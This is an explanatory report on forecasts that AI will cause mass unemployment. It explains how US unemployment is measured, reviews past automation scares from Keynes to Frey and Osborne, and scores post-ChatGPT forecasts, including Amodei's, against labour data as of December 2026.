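# Forecasts of AI-driven unemployment and what the labour-market data show

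## What the forecasts predict and how unemployment is measured

Forecasts of AI-driven unemployment are predictions that artificial intelligence will take over paid work faster than people can move into other jobs. Economists call this outcome technological unemployment, and the worry about it is older than computers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave a much-quoted recent forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published that May. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, half a point lower than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

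Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, five years after the interview, so the November figure does not refute it. If the labour force stayed at its November size, 10 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work and looking for a job, compared with the 6.9 million the bureau counted.

The forecasts made since 2022 are mostly about generative AI, systems that produce text, computer code or images on request. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Most of these systems use large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from enormous quantities of text. Industrial robots threatened manual jobs, but language models work on documents, which make up much of what office workers read and write. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, found that information-processing industries had the most work that such models could speed up,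 while manufacturing, agriculture and mining had less. Junior office staff seem especially at risk because they do much of the routine research and drafting.

In the sequence Axios described, employers stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally hand the work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves. The first two steps involve no layoffs. Whether they raise the unemployment rate depends on what the people who would otherwise have been hired do next, and on how the government classifies them.

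### How the United States counts the unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, usually called the household survey. Every month Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households, which yields information on roughly 110,000 people, and ask what each person did during one reference week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that interviewers never ask people whether they are unemployed. They ask about work and job search, and fixed definitions then sort everybody aged 16 and over into one of three groups. (The survey leaves out people on active military duty and those in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.)

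The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* counts people as employed if they did any work for pay or profit in the reference week, even for one hour. If a programmer is laid off in March and starts a full-time job at a garden centre in April at half her old pay, the survey counts her as employed in both February and April. There is no official total of underemployed people that would include her. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this to the difficulty of finding objective criteria that a monthly survey could use.

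A person is unemployed if they had no job in the reference week, could have started one, and actively looked for work at least once in the previous four weeks. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count, whether or not they are looking for work. In one of the bureau's fictional examples, Steve counts as unemployed because he lost his job when an aircraft plant closed and has been contacting other local businesses to find work.

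Everyone else is outside the labour force. Most are retired, studying or looking after family, but some would like a job. Suppose a graduate applies for analyst posts all spring, hears nothing and gives up in July. By September more than four weeks have passed since his last application, so he no longer counts as unemployed, even if he would start a job immediately. Reading job advertisements doesn't change this, because the bureau treats it as passive search. A student who applies in April for a job starting in June is also outside the labour force, because she could not start work in April.

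The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed, and two ratios follow:

- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labour force × 100
- labour force participation rate = labour force ÷ population aged 16 and over × 100

When an unemployed person stops looking for work, both the unemployment rate and the participation rate fall. Suppose a town has 160 adults, of whom 96 work and 4 are looking for work. Its unemployment rate is 4 percent and its participation rate is 62.5 percent. If one of the four stops looking, the unemployment rate falls to about 3 percent and participation to 61.9 percent, though nobody has found a job. A fall in unemployment is therefore good news only if participation has not fallen, or has fallen for harmless reasons such as retirement.

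The bureau's broadest measure, U-6, also counts people who want a job, are available and have searched within the past year, along with part-time workers who want full-time hours but cannot get them. It would include the graduate for a year after his last search, but not the programmer at the garden centre. In November 2026, 5.5 million people outside the labour force wanted a job.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, estimated how much the official unemployment rate misses in the group that the forecasts single out. Among graduates aged 22 to 25 who were no longer studying, they also counted as unemployed those who wanted a job but were not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but even the expanded rate showed no statistically significant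 rise in summer 2026.

Because the household survey is a sample, small changes in its estimates mean little. The monthly estimate of the number of unemployed people has a 90 percent chance of being within about 300,000 of what a full census would find, which is equivalent to a little under 0.2 percentage points on the unemployment rate.

The same monthly release contains another headline number, the count of jobs gained or lost. It comes from the payroll survey, which collects data from about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. This survey counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs counts twice, and it omits farm workers and most of the self-employed. It measures employment much more precisely than the household survey does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* puts the smallest statistically significant monthly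 change at about 136,000 jobs in the payroll survey and about 600,000 employed people in the household survey. But the payroll survey divides jobs by industry and place, whereas the household survey also records a person's age, schooling and occupation, so researchers who want to compare occupations often use the household survey.

Neither survey would pick up every kind of harm. For example, the payroll survey does not count a freelance translator who loses half her commissions to a chatbot, and the household survey still counts her as employed. At most, the household survey would classify her as working part time for economic reasons.

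### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Public argument about AI and jobs often slides between four different claims:

1. AI can do a certain task, or make a person much faster at it.
2. Firms use AI for that task.
3. Firms employ fewer people in the occupation as a result.
4. The national unemployment rate rises.

Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the next. The claim about tasks has plenty of support. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI coding assistant finished their tasks 56 percent faster. AI use is further behind. The Census Bureau's business survey found that about 20 percent of firms used AI, though a household survey found that over 40 percent of employed people used it at work. Adoption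 is higher among larger firms.

Someone who uses AI at work may use it for only ten minutes a day. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, draw on surveys in which US workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours with generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts and produced no more than before, employment would have fallen by roughly 2 percent. The unemployment rate would have risen by about two percentage points if everyone who lost a job had kept looking for work. This calculation is crude, and AI use is still growing, but it suggests that the time savings workers reported up to mid-2026 were too small to produce an unemployment rate of 10 percent.

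Fewer jobs in one occupation does not necessarily mean a higher national unemployment rate either, because people who lose or never get those jobs may find others or stop looking. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, considered an extreme case in which every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, and found that national unemployment would rise from 4 percent to 13 percent. Reaching even the bottom of Amodei's range would therefore require about two thirds of those workers to be out of work and searching at the same time. Amodei's forecast covers both entry-level office jobs and the national rate, and it could be right about the jobs even if it is wrong about the rate.

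In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) estimate that language models have already raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points. The natural rate is roughly the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession. They consider the estimate very uncertain, and it is about the size of the sampling error in a single month's unemployment rate.

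### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who started from a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. Human judges and a language model rated each task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if this would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is an average over its tasks. A hypothetical job with four equally important tasks rated 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would score 0.625.

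A high exposure score doesn't show whether a worker will be replaced or will get more work done. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) also points out that the scores reflect what was technically feasible in early 2023, a limitation that others tend to omit when they reuse them.

Adoption is actual use, which researchers measure by asking firms or workers, by looking at records of what people do with AI products, or, as Ahn and Carollo did, by counting job advertisements that ask for AI skills. The gap between exposure and adoption can be wide. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, compared the Eloundou scores with records of how people use Claude, giving full weight to tasks that people had automated and half weight to tasks where Claude assisted a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share of tasks was 94 percent and the observed share was 33 percent. Eloundou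 and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions or the need for a human check may explain cases like this. Claude is only one product, so the 33 percent figure does not measure all AI use.

The ranking of occupations also depends on the measure. According to a review for Brookings, the Washington research institute, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on current use of it. A study that sorts workers by exposure may therefore compare different people from a study that sorts them by use.

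Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. It includes openings that firms never create, which leave no laid-off workers to count. The cause of a fall in hiring can be hard to identify. If a software company stops recruiting juniors because borrowing has become expensive, and buys an AI coding tool in the same year, the fall in hiring looks the same in the data as displacement would.

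### Comparing changes between groups

Researchers usually try to separate the effects of AI from other influences with a difference-in-differences comparison. They take a group that AI should affect and one that it should affect less, measure how each changed over the same period, and subtract one change from the other. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out.

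The following numbers are invented. They show employment in two occupations, with generative AI arriving at the end of 2022.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupation | 104,000 | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Less exposed occupation | 97,000 | 100,000 | 103,000 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the more exposed occupation lost 4,000 jobs and the less exposed one gained 3,000, so the difference-in-differences is −4,000 − 3,000 = −7,000. We can conclude that AI reduced employment in the exposed occupation by 7,000 jobs only if employment in the two occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) formally states this assumption, known as parallel trends.

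The 2019 column shows why the assumption fails here. In the three years before generative AI, the exposed occupation also lost 4,000 jobs while the other gained 3,000, so the gap between them was already widening by 7,000 jobs over three years. If this pre-trend simply continued, AI had no effect. Had the exposed occupation lost only 1,000 jobs between 2019 and 2022, the gap would have widened by 4,000, and one could argue that AI accounted for the remaining 3,000 of the later 7,000. Even that argument assumes the earlier trend would have continued unchanged without AI, which is hard to be sure of because the earlier years include a pandemic.

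Finding no pre-trend is reassuring but does not prove that a comparison is valid. The survey article *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives several reasons. Two groups can move together for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to what is being studied. A real pre-trend may be too faint to detect in noisy data. If researchers keep only the comparisons that pass the test, they will sometimes keep ones where chance hid a pre-trend. The Brookings review lists differences between occupations that could distort studies of AI, such as over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work.

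The method also measures only the gap between the groups, so a difference-in-differences would miss a rise in unemployment that was the same in every occupation. Conversely, Meng and Chen note that displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations can make the relative decline look larger. If 1,000 people move from the exposed occupation in the table to the other one, the gap widens by 2,000 while total employment stays the same.

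## Predictions of mass technological unemployment before 2022, and what followed

Amodei's forecast follows many similar ones. Since 1930, economists, activists and engineers have repeatedly warned that machines would soon put masses of people out of work, and most of these warnings are now old enough to check against official figures. National unemployment did not rise as they predicted, but particular groups of workers did lose their livelihoods, often without changing the national rate.

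### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term technological unemployment famous in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, notes that Keynes distinguished it from the unemployment that slumps cause, which he dealt with six years later in his *General Theory*. Keynes expected technological unemployment to be temporary.

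His dated forecast was for the period afterwards. He assumed that capital would grow by about 2 percent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 percent, and concluded that people in the advanced countries would live four to eight times as well in a hundred years, around 2030. He thought that at eight times the standard of living, most people would have what they needed and would prefer free time to more goods. They could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

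Keynes predicted that everyone would work short hours, not that some people would have no work. Kaushik Basu's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (Project Syndicate, 2024) calls the prediction "far off the mark". Keynes's 15-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, reports that the average American worker put in 2,440 hours in 1930 and 1,999 in 1964. Hours fell by about 13 a year, partly because more people chose part-time work. Even at that pace, the average would not reach 780 until the late 2050s.

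### The automation scare of the 1960s

US unemployment was 2.9 percent in 1953. It then rose and fell with the economy, but each recovery left it higher than the last. Computers were arriving in factories and offices in the same years, and many people linked them to rising unemployment. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public in the mid-1960s, when it seemed that machines might run assembly lines, do secretarial work and even replace managers.

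In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, arguing that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty. They reasoned that because most people get their income from a job, displaced workers would be unable to buy what the machines made, and their lost spending would put other people out of work too. They expected no significant job creation in the private sector in the coming years and no substantial drop in Black unemployment. They asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income.

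The signers cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. Official unemployment had been at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade, and about 15 percent among teenagers. The signers also thought that the official count of 4 million unemployed left out discouraged people who had stopped looking for work, and they put the number who wanted a job at over 8 million.

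Almost none of what they expected happened. Between 1964 and 1969, private employers added more than 9 million payroll jobs and the unemployment rate fell from 5.2 percent to 3.5 percent. The rate for Black and other non-white workers fell from nearly 10 percent to 6.4 percent but stayed about twice the white rate. Labour force participation rose from 58.7 to 60.1 percent, so people giving up the search for work does not explain the fall in unemployment. Participation rose mostly because more women went out to work, while men's participation fell by about a point.

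Congress had meanwhile set up the automation commission whose figures on working hours appear above. Unemployment was 5.1 percent when the law passed in August 1964 and 4.0 percent when the members finished their report early in 1966. (The Conversable Economist (2014), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, gives 5.0 and 3.8 percent, which match the series as it stands today.) The commission's explanation was mostly arithmetic. Unemployment falls only if

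output growth > labour force growth + productivity growth − yearly fall in hours worked

If output per worker rises 3 percent and the labour force grows 1 percent, demand must grow about 4 percent to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year and unemployment rose. The commission estimated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept it steady. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year, and by the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent.

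The commission agreed with the memorandum's signers that productivity growth had risen from about 2 percent a year before the Second World War to about 3 percent after it, but they disagreed about who could still find work. The signers believed that machines were overtaking less educated people. If so, extra spending should have done little for those workers. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Employers took on less educated workers once they had enough orders. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, but they agreed that the next decade's problems were not economically unsolvable.

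A defender of the memorandum could argue that the Vietnam War kept its forecast from coming true. The signers had written that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and the commission expected the war to lower unemployment further. However, the tax cuts of early 1964 came before the large troop build-up. In 1973, when the last American combat troops left Vietnam, unemployment was 4.9 percent, still lower than in 1964.

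The optimists' numbers were also imperfect. The commission published a projection of 88.7 million jobs for 1975 that assumed 3 percent unemployment, but a severe recession pushed the actual rate that year to 8.5 percent.

### Horses, and the end of work

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, who had won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming, and he thought computers and robots would do something similar to human labour. Farm horses did not move into other work when tractors arrived, however little they cost to feed. Leontief gave no date, which makes the claim hard to check, but US unemployment fell from 9.6 percent in 1983 to 5.3 percent in 1989, while the number of people in work rose from about 101 million to 117 million.

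The American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued in *The End of Work* (1995) that computers were eliminating jobs in factories, offices and shops at the same time, so services could no longer absorb workers who lost jobs in industry. He expected the new knowledge industries to employ only a small elite, and he proposed a shorter working week and public support for voluntary work. His forecast, too, covered the coming decades rather than a particular year. Over the next five years, US employment grew by about 12 million and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.0 percent.

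### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

The best known number in the whole debate comes from two Oxford researchers. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They worked in five steps:

1. They took descriptions of American occupations from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, and matched them to 2010 employment figures. This left 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs.
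2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the 702 by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations about which they felt most confident.
3. They described every occupation with nine scores for things that computers did badly. Three concerned perception and handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work spaces), two concerned creativity (originality, fine arts), and four concerned social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others).
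4. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. It learns a function f of the nine scores and converts f into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f). When f is 0 the probability is 50 percent, and when f is 2 it is 88 percent.
5. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations and added up the jobs. Occupations above 70 percent counted as high risk and those below 30 percent as low risk. High-risk occupations held 47 percent of jobs, medium-risk ones 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent.

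To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the classifier scored the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions. In 2013 there was no history of automation by these technologies to compare with.

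The classifier's results also contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* gives the example of restaurant servers, which the researchers had labelled as not automatable but the model gave a 94 percent probability of automation. Frey and Osborne treat such reversals as corrections, since they regard their labels as imperfect measurements. But they had picked these 70 occupations because they were confident in the labels, so this reversal could equally mean that the nine scores leave out something relevant about waiting tables.

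Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is a kind of exposure score with a cut-off, not a forecast of job losses. They wrote that the jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but made no attempt to estimate how many actually would be. They left out wages, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. Newspapers mostly treated the figure as a forecast. The Australian economists Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most headlines about robots taking half of all jobs to this study, and judged its predictions "anything but accurate" after six years.

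Michael Handel (2022), in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, looked at 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples of jobs in danger. Ten of them had been little affected by earlier computers, so robots and AI should have been the main technological threat. Jobs in those ten grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as jobs in general. The other 17, which older computer technology had already changed, grew by only 2.7 percent. Individual occupations differed enormously:

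| Occupation | Change in US jobs, 2008 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +49% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +9% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0% |
| Journalists | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −51% |

Even the steep falls are weak evidence for the forecasts. The bureau's researchers attribute the decline in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and the decline in programming jobs largely to work moving abroad. Jobs for software engineers who write applications, a separate category, grew by 83 percent.

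Handel also calculated that an occupation has to shrink by about 25 percent per decade to lose nearly half its jobs in twenty years, a loss on the scale of the headline figure. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held only 9 percent of jobs at the start.

Frey and Osborne had disclaimed any forecast of job counts, so this comparison is a fairer test of the headlines than of their work. They did write, though, that occupations with high scores were likely to give way to machines relatively soon, and high-scoring jobs did do worse than low-scoring ones. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared the two groups in 21 countries over about a decade. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs, and every country gained jobs overall. Workers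 with little schooling became more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because there were fewer of them.

So the ranking seems to have contained some information, and the mistake was to infer mass job loss from it. But all of these figures cover the years before ChatGPT. The growth in translators' jobs up to 2018, for instance, doesn't show what happened once language models could translate.

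### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read medical scans better than radiologists.

Handel used American Medical Association records to count US radiologists who mainly treated patients. There were 28,444 in 2000, 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians fell from 4.35 to 4.26 percent between 2016 and 2019, continuing a slow decline that had begun before Hinton's forecast. Hinton's ten-year forecast ran to 2026, so the 2019 count came too early to settle whether he was right. But he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

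Hinton had better support for his claim about interpreting images than for his advice to stop training radiologists. Handel cites numerous papers in which software matched or beat doctors at this task. But radiologists also do many other things, and demand for them depends on an ageing population and on what insurers pay for scans. Training a radiologist takes about ten years from the start of medical school, so if medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, a staffing shortage would be starting about now.

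### When the jobs really did go

Telephone operation is a clear case of a machine taking over an occupation. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. Because cities switched over at different times, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), could compare young women in cities that had automated with those in cities that had not yet.

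Most operator jobs in the automated cities disappeared. The young women who would have taken them found work about as often as earlier cohorts had, because other jobs, such as secretarial and restaurant work, were growing. Women who were already operators did much worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

The unemployment rate would have reflected little of the effect on displaced telephone operators, since it misses people who move to worse jobs or stop looking for work. The occupation kept shrinking, from about 51,000 US operators in 1999 to 5,000 in 2018, according to Handel's figures.

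Farming lost far more people. In his essay, Keynes expected farms, mines and factories to need only a quarter of their labour within his own lifetime, and American farms went a long way towards that. From 1947 to 1964 their productivity grew by 5.7 percent a year, fast enough to cut the labour needed for a given harvest to a quarter in 25 years, while output grew by only 1.4 percent a year. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which called this the most profound displacement of all.

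Some of those who left had a good education and did well. Many others had poor rural schooling and no skills that city employers wanted, and the commission described them as exchanging rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Black farm workers fared worst, because they reached the cities just as factories were cutting semi-skilled jobs and also faced discrimination.

Yet farms were losing only about 200,000 people a year, roughly 0.3 percent of national employment, while total employment rose by more than a fifth. Many who stayed on farms had too little work but still counted as employed. Unemployment also affected more people than the annual average shows. In 1964 about 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year.

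The third case involves imports rather than machines, but economists often use it as a guide because researchers have measured it well. US imports from China grew rapidly after 1990, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into local labour markets and measured how much each depended on industries that China was entering. A furniture town was highly exposed and a university town hardly at all. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

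In the exposed places unemployment rose, participation and wages fell, and more people claimed disability and other benefits. Imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Later work by these economists and colleagues put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 200,000 jobs a year in a labour force of around 150 million, and national unemployment was just 4.6 percent in 2007. The review for Brookings adds that such local losses tend to last. Earlier research on US states found that employment stayed on a lower path after a shock. The review's writer is somewhat reassured that office and clerical jobs, which are highly exposed to AI, are spread around the country, so people who lose one may find other work nearby.

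Handel's data give an idea of the usual scale of job losses in shrinking occupations. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent lost a total of 8.5 million jobs, while other occupations gained more than 28 million.

### How much the false alarms count

There have been fewer predictions of mass unemployment than many commentators imply when they argue that such predictions have always been wrong and so are probably wrong now. Keynes forecast more leisure, Frey and Osborne declined to forecast job losses, and Hinton was talking about one medical speciality. Only the 1964 memorandum, Leontief and Rifkin predicted that a large part of the workforce would have no work. All three predictions were about computers, so they may amount to a single test over thirty years rather than three separate ones.

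If we generously treat the three false alarms as independent tests, and assume that the technology had the same probability p of causing mass unemployment each time, the probability of all three being false alarms is (1 − p)³. This stays above 5 percent, the usual threshold in statistics, until p reaches 63 percent, so three false alarms are compatible with quite a high risk. Six would lower the limit to 39 percent, and twenty to 14 percent.

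Counting technologies instead of famous forecasts gives a much larger sample and a better argument against expecting a crisis. Electric motors, tractors, container ships and spreadsheets all saved labour on a huge scale, and none left a country with permanent mass unemployment. However, each of these inventions took over a fairly narrow set of tasks, which weakens the argument.

The sample of forecasts is also biased, because people retell the ones that failed. Anyone who said in 1999 that typists would soon be rare was right, as the number of word processors and typists in the US fell by 80 percent by 2018. Few people repeat that prediction, because it sounds obvious now. Handel's list of 27 occupations is less biased in this way, since he took his examples from the automation literature whether or not the predictions had come true. But writers choose vivid examples, such as surgeons and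 hamburger cooks, which may not represent the workforce.

Warnings about machines tend to get attention when jobs are already scarce. The table gives US unemployment in the year of each warning and in the last year before the next recession took hold.

| Warning | Unemployment that year | Unemployment later |
|---|---|---|
| Triple Revolution memorandum, 1964 | 5.2% | 3.5% (1969) |
| Leontief, 1983 | 9.6% | 5.3% (1989) |
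| Rifkin, 1995 | 5.6% | 4.0% (2000) |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 7.4% | 3.7% (2019) |

In 1983 and 2013 the United States was still recovering from a deep recession, and unemployment would probably have fallen regardless of computers. Those recoveries could have hidden a modest amount of technological unemployment. The choice of end years also favours the sceptics, since unemployment rose sharply in every recession that followed. When Amodei spoke, unemployment was only a little above 4 percent, so there was no large recovery still to come that could hide the effect of AI.

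The most serious objection is that workers displaced in the past had plenty of other work to move to that the new machines could not do. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became secretaries. Farm workers and their children moved to factories and then to offices, and some of the fastest changes in the mix of American occupations came during that shift, in the 1940s and 1950s. If AI can also do the new jobs, or can learn them as quickly as people can, displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move to.

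Two signers of the 1964 memorandum, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, raised this objection in a footnote, saying that machines, not people, would fill the new openings. They were wrong, because the computers of the time could not teach a class or sell a house. But researchers have also underestimated computers. Frey and Osborne reported that chat programs still failed to pass as human, expected highly creative work to resist automation for decades, and put most jobs in education, the arts and the media at low risk. Within about ten years, language models could hold long conversations and write stories.

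How much this matters depends on how much work remains that people do more cheaply than machines, or that customers want a person to do. Language models can draft letters, manage a diary and answer routine enquiries, which AT&T's switching machines could not, so the move into secretarial work that helped young women in the 1920s and 1930s would help far fewer people today.

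## Forecasts made since ChatGPT, and how they stand in December 2026

Since November 2022, AI executives, bankers, consultants and economists have forecast how many people AI will put out of work, or at least out of their present occupation. Most of these forecasts are for dates still years away. Among the few that have come due, outcomes have mostly contradicted predictions of quick job losses.

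Many of the forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. Amodei's company sells AI, so his warning that AI could replace half of all junior office staff is also a claim about how good its product is. Axios pointed out that he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's programming skills. Amodei said that critics who call this hype should ask what happens if he is right. He also suggested a levy of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue, which he said was against his own economic interest. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, has clients who trade shares in AI companies, McKinsey, a consulting firm, advises employers on adopting AI, and Citrini Research sells analysis to investors.

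A commercial interest doesn't always push a forecast in the same direction, though. Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei as Anthropic's head of economics, expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the next year. The table also includes a forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has long criticised how companies invest in AI.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
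|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 300 million jobs worldwide "exposed" to automation | None | Too vague to score |
| McKinsey, July 2023 | 12 million US job switches | 2030 | Open, but McKinsey has published a newer forecast |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, US unemployment at 10 to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open; unemployment was 4.0% in November |
| Employers in McKinsey's survey, mid-2025 | 32% expected AI to cut their headcount | Mid-2026 | Too high: 14% reported a cut |
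| Citrini Research, February 2026 | US unemployment at 10.2%, in a "scenario" | June 2028 | Open, but the job losses it dated to 2026 did not happen |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2026 | US unemployment at 4.5% | End of 2026 | Too high, with one month to go |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Net job losses below 2 to 4% | About 2031 | Open |
| McCrory, July 2026 | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Open and on course |
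| McKinsey, September 2026 | 6 to 16 million US workers may need a new occupation | 2035 | Open |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, and another 3% off employment from slower hiring | About ten years | Open |

### Forecasts that have already missed

In mid-2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's global survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later, and two thirds reported little or no change. The share expecting a reduction over the next year nevertheless rose to 39 percent. If respondents overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17 percent will report a reduction in 2027.

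A forecast that AI would soon replace mid-level programmers also failed. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company and others would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer. Axios took him and others to mean that mid-level programmers would soon be unnecessary, perhaps within the year. But in August 2026 software developers made up close to their highest ever share of the US labour force, according to the economist Guy Berger, quoted in Smith (2026), *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. Zuckerberg had mostly been talking about what AI could do, and that part has proved more accurate. Smith notes that software engineers write less and less code themselves and spend more of their time telling AI what to write and checking the results.

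Many people also expected a wave of AI layoffs in 2026. Goldman's economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that the layoff rate had "instead remained historically low" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). They now expect one more year in which employers hire little and fire little, with larger effects from AI "in subsequent years". This is partly because employers tend to save such cuts for a recession, and the economists don't forecast one for 2027. Their forecast of larger effects after 2027 has no end date, so it is much harder to prove wrong than the forecast of a layoff wave in 2026.

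Goldman Sachs' forecast for the unemployment rate itself was also too high. *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published in March, forecast a rise from 4.3 percent in January to 4.5 percent during the year, but the rate fell to 4.0 percent. The half-point error is modest by the standards of economic forecasting, but unemployment fell in a year when Goldman expected it to rise and AI to be the big story in the labour market.

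Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. In the story, companies lay off office staff, spend the savings on AI and then lay off more. Those workers spend less, which pushes other companies to do the same. The 1964 memorandum made much the same argument about lost wages and lost spending. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause a fall in share prices that week.

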